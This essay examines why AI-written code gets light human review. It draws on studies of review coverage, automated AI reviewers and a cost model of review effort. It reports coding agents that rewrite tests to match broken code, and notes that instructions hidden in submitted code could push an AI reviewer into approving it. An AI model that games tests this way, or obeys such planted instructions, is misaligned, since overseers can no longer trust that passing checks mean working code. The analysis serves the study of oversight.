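# Why AI-written code is lightly reviewed: hard checking or cheap failures?

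## The argument that starts from light review of AI-written code

In code review, a person other than the author reads a proposed change to a program before it is added to the shared code. Software teams have used code review for decades, alongside automatic tests and version control, which records every earlier state of the code. AI systems now write much of that code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) collects statements from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI writes 75% or more of their new code. A good deal of AI-written code gets only light review, meaning that nobody read it before it was added, or that somebody approved it without any sign of close reading.

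Some people take the light review of AI-written code as a warning about AI work in general. They argue that software has better tools for catching mistakes than law or policy work does, so if people barely check AI work in software, they will presumably check it even less well elsewhere. Others think light review is sensible because most software mistakes do little harm and can be undone in minutes, so a team that read every line would be wasting its time. Knowing what happens to a change before it reaches users helps in judging between these views.

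### One change, from pull request to rollback

Suppose a web shop asks an AI coding agent, a program that writes and edits code on request, to add a field for discount codes to the checkout page. The agent works on a separate copy of the code (a branch) and then opens a pull request, a proposal to merge the branch into the main code. On GitHub, a widely used site for hosting code, the pull request's page shows a description and discussion, the history of the edits, the results of automated checks, and the changed lines (GitHub, *About pull requests*). Suppose also that the agent has mistakenly pushed the "Pay" button slightly out of line by adding the new field.

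The first check is usually a test, a small program that runs part of the code and compares the result with the one its author expected. If the discount came off the total twice, a test of the total would probably catch it. Few teams write a test for the position of a button, so this change passes.

An AI author complicates the step in two ways. When GitHub's agent, Copilot, pushes a change, the automated workflows don't run by default until a person has looked at the change and started them, because some workflows can access passwords and other secrets. GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* adds that a project can switch this safeguard off. Agents can also edit the tests. In *Agentic Code Review*, the software engineer Addy Osmani (2026) warns of agents that change what a program does and then rewrite the test to match the broken behaviour. Passing tests therefore mean little until someone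 has read any edits to them.

A reviewer then reads the changed lines, comments, and approves the change or asks for another version. A person can notice things that no test covers, including that the shop never wanted the field on that page. How many defects reviewers catch depends heavily on the kind of review. In 1976 Michael Fagan of IBM described formal inspections, with a moderator, a reader and a recorder. *Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?* (2020) reports that, for one IBM system, inspection found 38 defects per thousand lines and tests of individual parts found 8. Inspection accounted for 82% of all the defects found for the released product.

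Hardly anyone kept inspecting like that. The programmer Kent Beck, in *Party of One for Code Review!*, recalls that teams found it tedious and settled for asking a colleague to take a look before the merge. The looser practice seems to catch less. *The End of Code Review* (2026) cites Bacchelli and Bird, who found that most review comments concern style, minor improvements and questions about intent. It also cites Czerwonka and colleagues, who concluded that reviews at Microsoft "do not find bugs" of the deep, logical sort. The paper argues for replacing human inspection with AI agents, so it may emphasize the evidence against human review. Still, Beck, whose newsletter was sponsored at the time by a seller of AI review tools, admits to approving changes he had not properly understood. He says the habit predates AI, which suggests that some light review would exist even without AI-written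 code.

A reviewer may well miss the shop's crooked button when reading only the code, but will see it at once on opening the page.

Many projects require a set number of approvals before a merge, and the person who asked Copilot for a change cannot supply one of them. Those approvals had to come from other people until September 2026, when administrators gained the option to count Copilot's automated review (an AI system commenting on or approving a change before a person does, or in place of one) toward the required number. In projects that use this option, a recorded approval no longer proves that a person looked at the change. According to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026), the option is off by default, and administrators can restrict it to chosen parts of the code. A company could, for example, let Copilot approve changes to page layouts but require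 a person to approve changes to payment code.

Merging catches few errors. Version control stops a merge if someone else has changed the same lines differently, and otherwise stores the new version alongside the old.

The shop then releases the change, which careful operators do in stages. Google's *Canarying Releases* acknowledges that tests do not cover every situation and that some defects will reach users. It therefore recommends a canary release, in which engineers send a small part of the traffic to the new version for a limited time and compare the results with the rest. In its worked example, a faulty version fails on 20% of requests. Releasing it to only 5% of traffic limits the overall error rate to 0.20 × 0.05, or 1%, and operators can withdraw it before most users encounter it.

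A canary detects faults that change a measurement. For a web page, Google suggests watching error codes and response times. A page with a crooked button loads at normal speed and returns no error, so the canary would miss the button. A customer, or an employee who happens to visit the page, would have to report it.

After the report, somebody reverts the change (undoes it in the shared code) or rolls the running site back to its earlier version. Rollback shortens the time that a known defect affects users, though it doesn't help find defects. Without it, as Google notes, engineers have to diagnose the fault, write a repair and release it while users are still affected. Rollback also takes preparation. Google Cloud tells operators to have a rollback ready for every release, and warns that rolling back one service may suddenly remove a feature that another service depends on. The shop doesn't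 face these difficulties, and its button is back in line within a few minutes.

### The best-case argument

The pessimistic inference treats software as the most favourable case for checking AI work, and then reasons downward to the less favourable ones. Written out, this best-case argument has four premises:

1. Software has better tools for checking work than most fields have.
2. People nevertheless review AI-written code lightly.
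3. They review it lightly because checking it is hard.
4. Checking is harder still in most other fields.

Therefore, people will check AI work in those other fields even worse than they check code.

The first premise is plausible as a comparison. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives the example of a site like Instagram, which takes a team of engineers years to write, though anyone can quickly verify whether it works. Seeing that a site works now is much easier than showing that its code has no defects. But the premise is only that code is easier to check than other work, and it is hard to think of an equivalent of a test suite for a strategy memo.

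A good deal of evidence supports the second premise. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) found no review on most of the AI-generated pull requests in a GitHub dataset. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) reports that the share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68% at one company it followed.

But code can be "reviewed lightly", as in the second premise, without being "checked badly", as in the conclusion. In *Software 2.0*, the developer Aaron Stannard writes that he rarely reads the AI-written code in one of his security-critical projects, and he credits this partly to strong automatic verification. If he is right, his code is lightly reviewed and well checked. He also thinks most projects lack the properties that make this possible, so his case probably doesn't explain light review in general. It does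 mean that light review is weaker evidence of bad checking than it first appears.

The inference depends on the third premise, which supplies a cause for light review. The other premises describe a habit in one field and a difference in tools between fields, and without a cause they give no reason to expect the habit to worsen. For example, people seldom proofread text messages, although the messages are short and the phone underlines misspelled words, because a typo hardly matters. That is no reason to expect them to proofread a job application even less, since a typo there might matter. Many people also accept the terms of a loan or an insurance policy unread, even though those terms can matter very much, because reading them takes an evening and some legal training. The two habits look the same from the outside, but only the second would lead anyone to expect less reading as documents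 get longer and more technical.

Light code review could reflect a loss of ability or a loss of will. Bodkin and colleagues quote an OpenAI researcher, Daniel Selsam, who wrote that human researchers are losing "the ability and the will" to take ownership of research that AI models drive. The best-case argument depends on the loss of ability. People might lose the will because they cannot do the task, but they might also correctly judge that it is seldom worth doing.

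### Two explanations, a button and a dose limit

According to the difficulty explanation, review is light because finding defects takes too much effort or because even careful readers cannot find them reliably. Osmani makes the first argument. He says review used to keep pace because a senior engineer could read code faster than a junior one could write it, but agents now write code faster than a senior engineer can read it. He adds that review has become harder because teams usually discard the agent's reasoning once the code is written, so the reviewer has to work out what the change was for. Bodkin and colleagues also expect the volume of code to overwhelm human oversight long before AI writes code that experts cannot understand.

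The cheap-failure explanation contradicts the third premise. On this account, review is light because a missed defect usually does little harm and can be undone. Reviewers might find more defects if they tried, but they mostly have no good reason to try. Osmani also makes this case. He thinks the depth of review should depend on a change's "blast radius", meaning what happens when it breaks, and he considers light review reasonable for someone working alone on a project without users, provided the tests are real.

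The crooked button fits the second account. A comparable slip could occur in an infusion pump, which delivers a drug into a patient's body at a controlled rate. The pump's software blocks any dose above a hard limit, which the clinician cannot override. Suppose a change sets that limit at 50 milligrams an hour where the pharmacist meant 5. The pump shows no error, because nothing is wrong according to its settings. If a nurse then types an extra zero, the pump delivers the dose. Correcting the limit the next morning protects only later patients.

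Even a milder fault is slow to fix. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA)'s *Class 2 Device Recall Plum Solo Precision IV Pump* (2026) covers 13,613 pumps that could start a dose outside a soft limit without showing the alert. The FDA attributes the fault to a software design change. Health Canada's *Plum Solo and Plum Duo Precision IV Pumps* adds that the manufacturer found the fault in internal testing, that it appears only when a drug's settings combine a maximum dose with soft limits on a bolus (a single larger dose), and that hard limits still worked. The manufacturer wrote to its customers and asked clinicians to look for a particular icon while it developed a software update, because it could not simply restore the previous version on every pump. Releasing a change is also slower than at the web shop, which needed one approval at most. The FDA (2014) recommends that manufacturers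 submit a safety assurance case, a structured argument with evidence that the device is safe, before they market a new, changed or modified pump.

Software may therefore be the best case both for checking work and for recovering from mistakes. The best-case argument includes the first advantage but omits the second, even though easy recovery gives people less reason to check. In fields where checking is harder, mistakes may also do more damage. The difficulty would discourage review, while the greater damage would encourage it.

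The pump example does not settle whether code is lightly reviewed because checking is hard or because failures do little harm, since it differs from the button on both counts. The wrong limit does more harm, and it is harder to spot because 50 looks as plausible as 5 to a reader who does not know the drug. The FDA's account of its research on pump software contains some support for each explanation. The FDA writes that a modern pump may have more than 100,000 lines of code, that design errors are difficult to detect, and that comprehensive testing of a whole system is beyond the state of the art for all but the simplest systems. It also reports that stronger verification methods were adopted first in aerospace and car making, where the cost of failure is high enough to justify the investment.

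If the difficulty explanation is right, even reviewers who badly want to find defects will miss many of them or run out of time. Review will be light on dangerous changes as well as trivial ones, and it will improve when the code is made easier to check. The button example is hard to explain this way, because looking at a page takes seconds. If reviewers approve changes that small without checking them, difficulty is very unlikely to be the reason, unless two hundred of them arrive in a day.

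The cheap-failure explanation depends on different conditions. Most missed defects would really have to have minor consequences, including those that nobody notices for a month. The people who skip review would have to know beforehand which changes carry so little risk, and read closely when a change is more like the dose limit. Osmani doubts that they always adjust in time. In his account, teams keep the habits of solo work a few months too long after their project begins to attract users. Close reading would also have to find defects, because otherwise having a reason to read closely would help little.

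A team can skip review both because mistakes take a long time to find and because they do little harm. An hour of review is worthwhile when it prevents a loss greater than the value of the hour, and each of these conditions makes that less likely. Once a mistake could hurt someone, such a team might start reading the code closely, or it might want to and find that it can't.

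## How much human review AI-written code gets

Studies differ in what they count as human review. Suppose the employee who asked for the web shop's discount field glances over the agent's change and merges it. A researcher who counts any human activity on the pull request will treat the change as reviewed, but one who requires activity from somebody other than the operator (the person who ran the agent) will not. If a colleague also clicks "approve" without a word, the change meets the stricter definition, but not one that requires written comments. None of these counts shows whether anybody noticed the crooked button. To measure defects found, a researcher has to know which defects the change contained and then check how many the review turned up.

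These measures can move in opposite directions, and for AI-written code they do.

### A company that set out to double its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* is the most detailed record from inside a company. It covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026 at a mid-sized firm that makes customer-support software. In June 2025, the chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The firm did not cap spending on its AI coding tools. By the end of the period, it labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored.

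The study was designed mainly to measure output. Developers adopted the tools in different months, so the researchers compared each developer's monthly pull requests before and after adoption, using colleagues whose AI use did not change in those months as a control group. This supports a causal claim about how much code people produced. The review figures are weaker evidence because they are a single company-wide trend with no comparison group, and the researchers only describe it.

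The trend is large, though. The share of pull requests reviewed by a human fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to about 21%. Automated review rose from about 19% to about 84%, overtaking human review within months of the announcement.

Silent approvals stayed at about 50% of pull requests throughout, so nearly all of the lost human review was review with comments. People were reviewing more than before, but the code was growing faster than they could review it. The firm was producing 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, with only 1.5 times as many reviewers. The median reviewer still wrote about three commented reviews a month and roughly doubled their silent approvals. On these figures, the number of pull requests with a written human comment probably rose by about two thirds (3.1 × 21/39 ≈ 1.7), although their share nearly halved.

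Reviewers did not review AI-written changes more lightly than other changes. Among pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusted for size, those labeled as AI-written were about as likely as the rest to get a human review. After the announcement, they drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to go from the first human review to the merge. The firm decided which changes got the label, so the comparison may reflect other differences. Still, the firm seems to have reviewed all of its code more lightly once AI had multiplied the amount of it.

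Careful review did not get faster. Before the surge, the slowest tenth of changes with a commented review took at least 63 hours from the first edit to the merge. That figure peaked near 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. The firm kept up by merging more of its changes without human review, and late in the period it began approving some automatically.

The share of changes that were reverted, a sign of defects that got past review, fell slightly. Reverts per developer rose by a factor of about 1.4, but total pull requests per developer rose by a factor of about 1.8. In the week after merging an AI-labelled change, an author was about 5 percentage points more likely to make a bug fix in the same repository (a project's store of code) than after merging other changes. But the author was also about 5 points more likely to add a new feature, which suggests busy authors more than faulty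 code.

The researchers warn against making too much of this. The firm may have put the AI label on safer changes, and growth in the total number of changes dilutes the share of reverts. Counting reverts and quick fixes also leaves out many defects and incidents, as well as code that is slowly becoming harder to maintain. The researchers found no sign of a sudden drop in quality, but say they cannot rule out some harm. A revert also happens only if somebody notices the defect and chooses to undo the change instead of patching it, so these figures would not include, for example, a wrong dose limit that nobody has run into yet.

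### Public projects, and who counts as a reviewer

On GitHub's public projects, however, human review of agent-written code seems to have become more common. For *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) sampled 3,000 repositories in which both agents and people had opened pull requests, and collected the histories of 2,860 of them up to February 2026. In mid-2025, more than half of the agent-authored pull requests that these projects merged had no human review. By February 2026 the share had fallen to roughly 12%, close to the steady rate of about 14% for changes by people. Duma and colleagues' earlier finding, that most AI-generated pull requests in a GitHub dataset had no review, is closer to the mid-2025 figure than to the February 2026 one.

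Even at the start, merging agents' work unread was the habit of a minority. The median project's share of unreviewed merges was near zero in every month, for agents and people alike. In May 2025, 34% of the projects with agent-authored changes merged all of them without review, and by February 2026 only 13% did. (The rate also varied a good deal with the type of change.)

But the 12% figure has a generous definition behind it. It treats a change as reviewed even if the only person who took part was the operator. Agarwal and colleagues also sorted merged pull requests by who took part in the review, averaging over projects and over the whole period:

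| People who took part in the review | Agent-authored | Human-authored |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| Only the author or operator | 40.1% | 21.5% |
| One other person | 4.6% | 18.7% |
| Several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |

(The shares in the top row are higher than the 12% and 14% above because they include the early months and give a tiny project the same weight as a huge one.)

Whether agent-written code gets more independent review than human-written code depends on whether the operator counts as a reviewer or as the author. If the agent is the author, the operator is a reviewer, and the last three rows all count as independent review. The agents' figure is then 65.5%, against 48.0% for people, whose comments on their own code don't count. If the agent is a tool, like a very elaborate text editor, the operator is an author checking their own work, and the agents' figure drops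 to 25.4%, about half the figure for people. Agarwal and colleagues regard both readings as defensible.

GitHub's approval rules support the second reading, since the operator who asked Copilot for a change cannot supply a required approval. This makes sense because an employee who asked for a discount field on the checkout page is the person least likely to object that the shop never wanted one. But the operator did not write the code and may well spot a mistake that its author would overlook. The best-case argument is about whether people check AI work at all, so the operator's reading of the code should arguably count to some extent there, if it happened. A comment from the operator on the pull request is weak evidence that it did.

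The same ambiguity probably explains a large gap between two figures in *On Autopilot?* (Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues, 2026). The study counted pull requests that had no comments or reviews except from AI bots and whoever opened the request. These made up 79.0% of merged requests that a person had opened with an agent's help, but only 1.3% of requests opened from an agent's own account, merged or not. Such a large gap is unlikely to reflect a real difference in how often other people respond. The person running the agent probably counts as an outsider when the agent opens the request, but as its creator when that person opens it.

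Leaving out the creator's own comments cannot explain the difference from human work, because the count for merged requests written without an agent leaves them out too, and only 19.8% of those had no outside comment or review. The gap was widest for newcomers, meaning contributors with no earlier code in the project. As one would expect, newcomers who worked without AI got plenty of comments. When newcomers worked with an agent, about 87% of their merged requests had no outside comment, and the average request was merged within about four hours. Gao and colleagues suspect that these were mostly easy jobs, but they did not analyse the reasons.

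### Reviewers who say less

Even when someone other than the operator reviews the code, their reviews may become more superficial with practice. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent-authored pull requests on GitHub between January and July 2025. Between the first tenth of each person's reviews and the last, the share that ended in approval rose from 27.9% to 42.4%. The share that requested changes halved, from 11.2% to 5.6%, and comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 per review to 0.79.

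In the same repositories, the approval rate for human-written pull requests fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, so these projects don't seem to have simply become more lenient. The agents' pull requests did not get smaller either.

Yu and colleagues think the most likely cause is habituation, in which a reviewer who has approved many sound changes stops examining new ones closely. Their main reason is that reviewers who approved more often also commented less. They argue that a reviewer whose trust had grown for good reasons would approve more often but inspect just as closely.

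This conclusion seems premature. Reviewers who inspect code equally closely will write fewer comments if it contains fewer mistakes, and all four main agents received updates during 2025. Reviewers also have good reason to inspect code less if their trust in it is justified. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct measure of code quality, and that the rising approvals would be rational if the agents improved. The data show that reviewers commented less and approved more, but not whether this was justified.

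Agarwal and colleagues cite this result as the opposite of their own, and the two results do conflict on whether oversight is getting stronger or weaker. But the measurements are compatible, because they cover different things and mostly different periods. Yu and colleagues studied what people do once they are reviewing, mostly before the summer of 2025. Coverage, which is whether anyone reviews at all, grew mostly after that. A project could easily start requiring human approval for every agent-written change and then get approvals that take ten seconds each. At the company in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, silent approvals held steady while commented reviews fell, so a count of approvals alone would have missed most of the change.

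Some checking happens before a pull request exists, and GitHub's records don't show it. Sonar, which sells automatic code-checking tools, surveyed more than 1,100 professional developers for its 2026 State of Code report. Only 48% said they always verify AI-written code before committing it (saving it to the project's history), although 96% did not fully trust such code. Sonar promotes its product as a remedy on the same page, so it has an interest in making the gap between distrust and checking look wide. The 52% who don't always verify the code could also include developers who check nearly all of it, as well as those who check none. Still, the survey makes it hard to assume that an operator has read the code when no one else has.

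### Whether automated review fills the gap

An automated reviewer now checks most of the changes at the company in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*. If it finds the problems a person would have found, the code there is checked at least as well as before, even though people review less of it.

*The End of Code Review* argues that companies should complete this change deliberately. It agrees with the pessimists that human review of agents' code has become a rubber stamp. The code looks right and the tests pass, and finding a subtle error would require tracing data through the program, which someone reading the changed lines can hardly do. Reviewers also don't gain hours when agents write more code. An AI reviewer can read the full files, the tests and the project's history for every change, at any hour. The paper therefore proposes having an independent agent approve routine changes.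 People would step in when the agent is unsure or when a change crosses a set risk threshold, as in regulated code that a named person must answer for.

A reader can fully accept the difficulty explanation and still reject the pessimistic conclusion if machines can do the checking that people can't. The paper presents no new measurements of whether they can, but it does address some serious objections. An AI reviewer may approve a faulty change without any sign of doubt, so the paper recommends running several independent reviewers, possibly built on different models, and requiring them to agree. A model may also overlook security flaws that a related model tends to introduce when writing code, so the paper recommends leaving the security check to AI models that specialise in it. Someone could also hide instructions in the submitted code telling the AI reviewer to approve it, and the paper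 acknowledges no complete defence against this exists.

Yang, He and colleagues (2026) measured how often AI reviewers find known bugs in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* They collected 1,000 review tasks from 98 open-source projects, each built on a past change containing a bug that people had later confirmed and fixed. Human reviewers had caught the bug before the merge in half of the tasks and missed it in the other half. The AI reviewers were given no hint that the changes contained bugs. The best of them, Claude Opus 5, identified the known bug among its top five comments in 71.9% of the tasks, for about three dollars per task. Claude Opus 4.6, released five months earlier, did so in 47.7%.

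Opus 5 caught 64.2% of the bugs that human reviewers had missed, which is a strong argument for using it. But it missed about a fifth of the bugs they had caught, which is an argument against using it alone. Yang and colleagues calculate that human reviewers and the agent together would have caught 82.1% of all the bugs.

That total is probably optimistic, since it depends on people reviewing just as well when they can see the agent's comments. Yang and colleagues cite a controlled study in which AI-written reviews led expert developers to find more minor problems but no additional serious ones, and saved them no time. Human reviewers score 50% here because the researchers chose the tasks that way, and the collection cannot include bugs that everybody has missed, so the score does not show that human reviewers find half of all bugs. The test does not measure how many defects human reviewers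 find in AI-written code, and it does not penalise an AI reviewer for false alarms.

The AI reviewers did up to 25.5% worse on 800 further tasks from two large company repositories, where more of the bugs could be recognised only with knowledge of the wider project. This matters because the steepest recorded shift to automated review also took place on private company code. That record ends in April 2026, only two months after the release of Opus 4.6. If the firm's review bots were about as good as that model, they would have missed half of the bugs of this kind, and perhaps more on unfamiliar private code. (Most of the benchmark's authors work at Microsoft, whose Copilot tool they used to run the models. They nevertheless conclude that people should stay involved.)

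In *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality*, Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues (2026) reach the same conclusion from GitHub pull requests. Projects merged 45.2% of the requests on which only AI reviewers had commented, compared with 68.4% of those on which only humans had. In 60% of the 98 AI-only requests that were closed without a merge, fewer than a third of the AI's comments raised a substantive problem.

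This evidence is weaker than it looks. A low merge rate doesn't by itself show that review was bad, because a reviewer who blocks faulty code also lowers the rate. A pull request that no person commented on may have been one nobody wanted, which would have failed whatever the AI reviewer wrote. Chowdhury and colleagues did not measure how noisy the comments were on the successful pull requests reviewed only by AI, so they cannot show that noise made the others fail.

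Automated review may not save human time. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (Xu, Medappa and Tunc, 2026) studied open-source projects after GitHub introduced its Copilot reviewer in 2025. Reviews of human-written pull requests became faster, but people also submitted more of them at first, and bots continued to submit more than before. Maintainers' total workload went up because a person still made the final decision on each pull request. Most of the bots in the study followed fixed rules and were not AI agents, so the result is better evidence about how contributors respond to quick feedback than about AI-written code.

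An AI reviewer can therefore partly replace a human one. It catches severe bugs well, and human reviewers did clearly better only on problems that make code harder to maintain. The gap it leaves is probably larger in private code than in public projects, but that gap has been shrinking quickly.

### How far the description holds

Most agent-written code in the public projects in the GitHub sample used to go in without any human review, but by early 2026 this happened about as rarely as with human-written code. However, roughly three quarters of agent-authored changes still had no reviewer besides the operator, compared with about half of human-authored ones.

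Light review is now normal at the company. By April 2026, about 79% of its pull requests had no written human comment. Chowdhury and colleagues quote a 2025 industry report that puts the figure at 80% for projects that use AI review. Some reviewers may have read the code carefully and found nothing to comment on, so 79% is best treated as an upper limit on the share of pull requests that were lightly reviewed.

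But the same count gives about 61% for the period before AI wrote much of the company's code. Most of its pull requests already went through without written comments from a reviewer when people were writing nearly all of them. The volume of AI-written code, or the fact that nobody can ask the agent about its reasoning, might explain the later rise of eighteen points, but the initial 61% must have had some other cause.

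## When skipping review is rational: a simple cost model

Reviewers at the customer-support firm left most changes without a written comment even before AI wrote much of the code. One possible reason is that reading those changes closely would have taken more effort than it saved. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) argues that when the harm from a missed defect feels remote, a shallow review is rational even for someone who means to be careful.

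A simple model shows when skipping review is rational, and how the two explanations, hard checking and cheap failures, fit together. The model is only an illustration, with round numbers that keep the arithmetic easy and don't describe any real team.

### What an hour of reading is worth

Suppose a change contains a serious defect with probability p. If the defect gets past review, it costs L dollars more than it would have cost to fix during review (the escape loss). An hour of review costs w dollars. If there is a defect, a reviewer who reads for h hours finds it with probability

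D(1 − exp(−kh)).

Here k is the checking speed. The term exp(−kh) starts at 1 and shrinks toward 0 as the hours h increase, faster when k is larger. With k = 1, a reviewer finds 63% of the defects detectable by reading in the first hour, and 63% of the rest in the second. With k = 0.1, the reviewer finds only about 10% of the remaining detectable defects each hour. D is the detection ceiling, the share of defects that a reviewer with unlimited time would find. If D = 0.8, a fifth of the defects will get through however long the review lasts.

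On average, the change then costs the team

wh + pL[1 − D(1 − exp(−kh))],

which is the price of the review plus the expected loss from defects that survive it.

Reading for longer costs w per hour and saves pLDk·exp(−kh) per hour. The saving is largest at the start, when the most defects are still there to find, so if the first minute isn't worth its price, no later minute will be. At h = 0 the saving is pLDk per hour. Review therefore pays only if

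pLDk > w.

If it does pay, the reviewer should keep reading until the saving has fallen to w per hour. Solving pLDk·exp(−kh) = w for h gives the best length of review:

h = (1/k) ln(pLDk/w).

Some expected loss remains even then. The defects that reading cannot find account for pL(1 − D) of it. The findable defects that the reviewer hadn't reached when time was up account for pLD·exp(−kh), which equals w/k at the best length. The remaining loss is

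pL(1 − D) + w/k.

The w/k part does not depend on p or L, so although a more dangerous change justifies a longer review, the reviewer should still stop when the remaining findable loss falls to w/k.

Now let p be 0.05 and w be $100:

| Escape loss (L) | Checking speed (k) | Detection ceiling (D) | Best review | Cost of review | Remaining loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 1 | 1 | none | $0 | $50 |
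| $1,000 | 0.1 | 1 | none | $0 | $50 |
| $1 million | 1 | 1 | 6.2 hours | $621 | $100 |
| $1 million | 0.1 | 1 | 39.1 hours | $3,912 | $1,000 |
| $1 million | 1 | 0.8 | 6.0 hours | $599 | $10,100 |

(In the top two rows nobody reviews the change, so the whole expected loss of 0.05 × $1,000 remains.)

### Where the model comes from

Most of the mathematics is old. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) derives nearly the same results for a worker who checks an AI's draft, with costs in minutes and no detection ceiling. It counts the cost of repairing a defect separately from the cost of letting it through, and the difference corresponds to L. Lijo credits the core result to B. O. Koopman, who first set out his search theory in a 1946 report for the US Navy. That theory covers how long to look for something that may not be there. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi,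 2026) uses the same exponential curve for workers who decide both whether to hand a task to an AI and how hard to check the result.

The ceiling has a precedent in software engineering. In *A Model and Sensitivity Analysis of the Quality Economics of Defect-Detection Techniques*, Wagner (2006) assigns each pair of defect and technique a "difficulty", the probability that the technique misses the defect after a given amount of effort. He hypothesizes that difficulty falls exponentially with effort, but fixes it at 1 when the technique can't find the defect.

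Huang and Boehm (2006), in *How Much Software Quality Investment Is Enough*, used standard models of software cost and quality to work out when a team should stop testing and release. *Determining how much software assurance is enough?* applies the same approach to start-ups, routine business and high finance, balancing the risk of too little assurance against the risk of too much.

Nobody has firmly established the shape of the detection curve, though. Wagner says he lacked the data, and suggests that for reviews the difficulty might fall linearly. Reviewers would then find as many defects in each hour as in the one before, and it would be best to review everything or nothing. Whether review is worthwhile would still depend on the product of the likelihood of a defect, the loss and the rate of finding defects, so the main results below don't require an exponential curve.

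### One product, two explanations

The teams in the top two rows of the table behave the same way, although one finds defects ten times faster. An hour of reading would cost either team $100 and save the faster team about $32 and the slower team about $5.

In general, if a team rightly skips review, an observer learns only that pLDk is no greater than w. With L at $1,000, that means Dk is at most 2. This holds both for code in which a defect takes an hour to find on average and for code that nobody could check in a year. Skipped review on low-stakes changes therefore cannot show whether checking is hard or easy.

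It may not make sense to ask which explanation is correct for such a team. The difficulty explanation is about k and D, and the cheap-failure explanation is about L, but all three are multiplied together on the same side of the inequality. For the faster team, review would begin to pay if L rose above $2,000 or, at L = $1,000, if k rose above 2. Similarly, if either a higher salary or a shorter commute would have persuaded someone to take a job, it would be odd to insist that only one of these was the reason they turned it down.

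The teams start to differ when failures cost more. The faster team should begin reviewing once the escape loss L passes $2,000, and the slower team only once it passes $20,000. At $10,000, an observer could tell the teams apart because only the faster one would be reviewing. At $1 million, both should review, and the slower team should spend much longer doing so.

Agarwal and colleagues draw a similar conclusion from their GitHub data, which show how review is changing but cannot settle why. For the best-case argument, this means that light review of changes whose failures do little harm neither supports nor refutes the third premise, that people review lightly because checking is hard. Showing that most bugs are harmless does not show that people could check the harmful ones, though defenders of the cheap-failure explanation sometimes write as if it did. In the model, a team with k = 0.001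 would reasonably skip reviewing the harmless changes but would have serious trouble checking the harmful ones.

### Slow checking and the detection ceiling

Code can be hard to check because review is slow (a low k) or because even a long review misses many mistakes (a low D). These two problems have very different consequences when a mistake would do serious damage.

A team can make up for slow checking by spending more on review. In the fourth row of the table, the slower team spends $3,912 on review instead of $621, and its remaining loss is $1,000 instead of $100. It could reduce that loss to $100 by reading for about 62 hours in total, but the extra 23 hours would cost $2,300 and save only $900.

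Spending more on review cannot overcome the ceiling D. With D = 0.8 and L = $1 million, unlimited review time would still leave an expected loss of $10,000. Raising D from 0.8 to 1 would be worth nearly $10,000 per change to this team, whereas raising k from 0.1 to 1 would be worth about $4,200 to the slower team.

The best review lasts 6.2 hours without a ceiling and 6.0 hours with one, so timesheets would hardly show the difference. But the remaining expected loss is about a hundred times larger with the ceiling. A team that wrongly believed it had no ceiling would review for only about 13 minutes too long. More seriously, it would then release the change believing that about $100 of expected loss remained.

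Even a record of how many defects somebody caught may not separate the two problems. Huang and colleagues illustrate their model with one clinician's readings of 38 chest X-ray cases. The clinician's diagnoses fully matched the experts' in 44.7% of the cases without the AI and 39.5% with it, while the AI alone matched them in 36.8%. They infer that the clinician caught about 9% of the AI's errors, and spent about 60% as long on checking as on diagnosing a case unaided. Their detection curve has no ceiling, so in their terms this clinician is a slow checker. But someone who spotted 9% of the errors at a glance and could never have found the rest would produce exactly the same figures. To tell these apart, a researcher would need to see what the same person catches in reviews of different lengths. (Huang and colleagues present the exercise as an illustration, and don't claim that it tests their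 model.)

Each ceiling applies to only one checking technique, however, and a team can add another. Wagner's model multiplies the difficulties of successive techniques, because people usually combine techniques that find partly different defects. For the web shop's crooked button, D is close to 0 for someone reading the code and close to 1 for someone opening the page. If a second technique found half of the defects that reading cannot find, the $10,000 would fall to $5,000. The main concern is then the defects that every technique the team can afford would miss.

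### Why the length of a review says little

Making code easier to check can shorten or lengthen the best review, depending on L, so hours of review are not a reliable measure of difficulty. At L = $1 million, raising k from 0.1 to 1 cuts the best review from 39.1 hours to 6.2. At L = $10,000, the same change raises it from zero to 1.6 hours, because review was not worth starting at the lower k.

Making code easier to check lengthens the best review when pLDk/w is below e, about 2.7, and shortens it when pLDk/w is above e. Lijo finds the same pattern, with a turning point of about 2.8 in his example because he also counts repair time. So if a company buys a tool that makes code easier to understand and its reviews then get shorter, its reviewers may be working more efficiently or may have stopped paying attention. If the reviews get longer, the tool may well be working.

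Wagner's model also includes a setup cost, which the simple version leaves out. Reviewers of AI-written code may face one on every change if, as Osmani says, they first have to work out what the change was for. Suppose this takes half an hour, or $50, before they can find anything. With k = 1 and D = 1, review would then be worthwhile only when L reached about $4,700 instead of $2,000. At that point the best reading time would jump from zero to about 50 minutes, on top of the half hour, so a five-minute skim would never be the best choice. People who skim anyway may be able to find some defects without understanding the change, or may just want to satisfy a rule that requires an approval.

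### Other reasons to read less

Review may be light because defects are rare. With k = 1 and D = 1, review pays only if p is above 10% for a $1,000 change, or above 0.01% for a $1 million change. An AI that makes fewer mistakes can therefore justify less review, even if checking is just as hard and failures cost just as much.

A better AI author may not make the released code any safer. If p falls from 5% to 0.5% at L = $1 million, the best review time drops from 6.2 hours to 3.9, but the remaining loss stays at $100. Lijo also concludes that, for anyone who checks optimally, a better AI saves time but reduces escaped errors only once it is good enough to leave unchecked. With a ceiling of 0.8, the remaining loss does fall, from $10,100 to $1,100, because fewer defects also means fewer unfindable ones.

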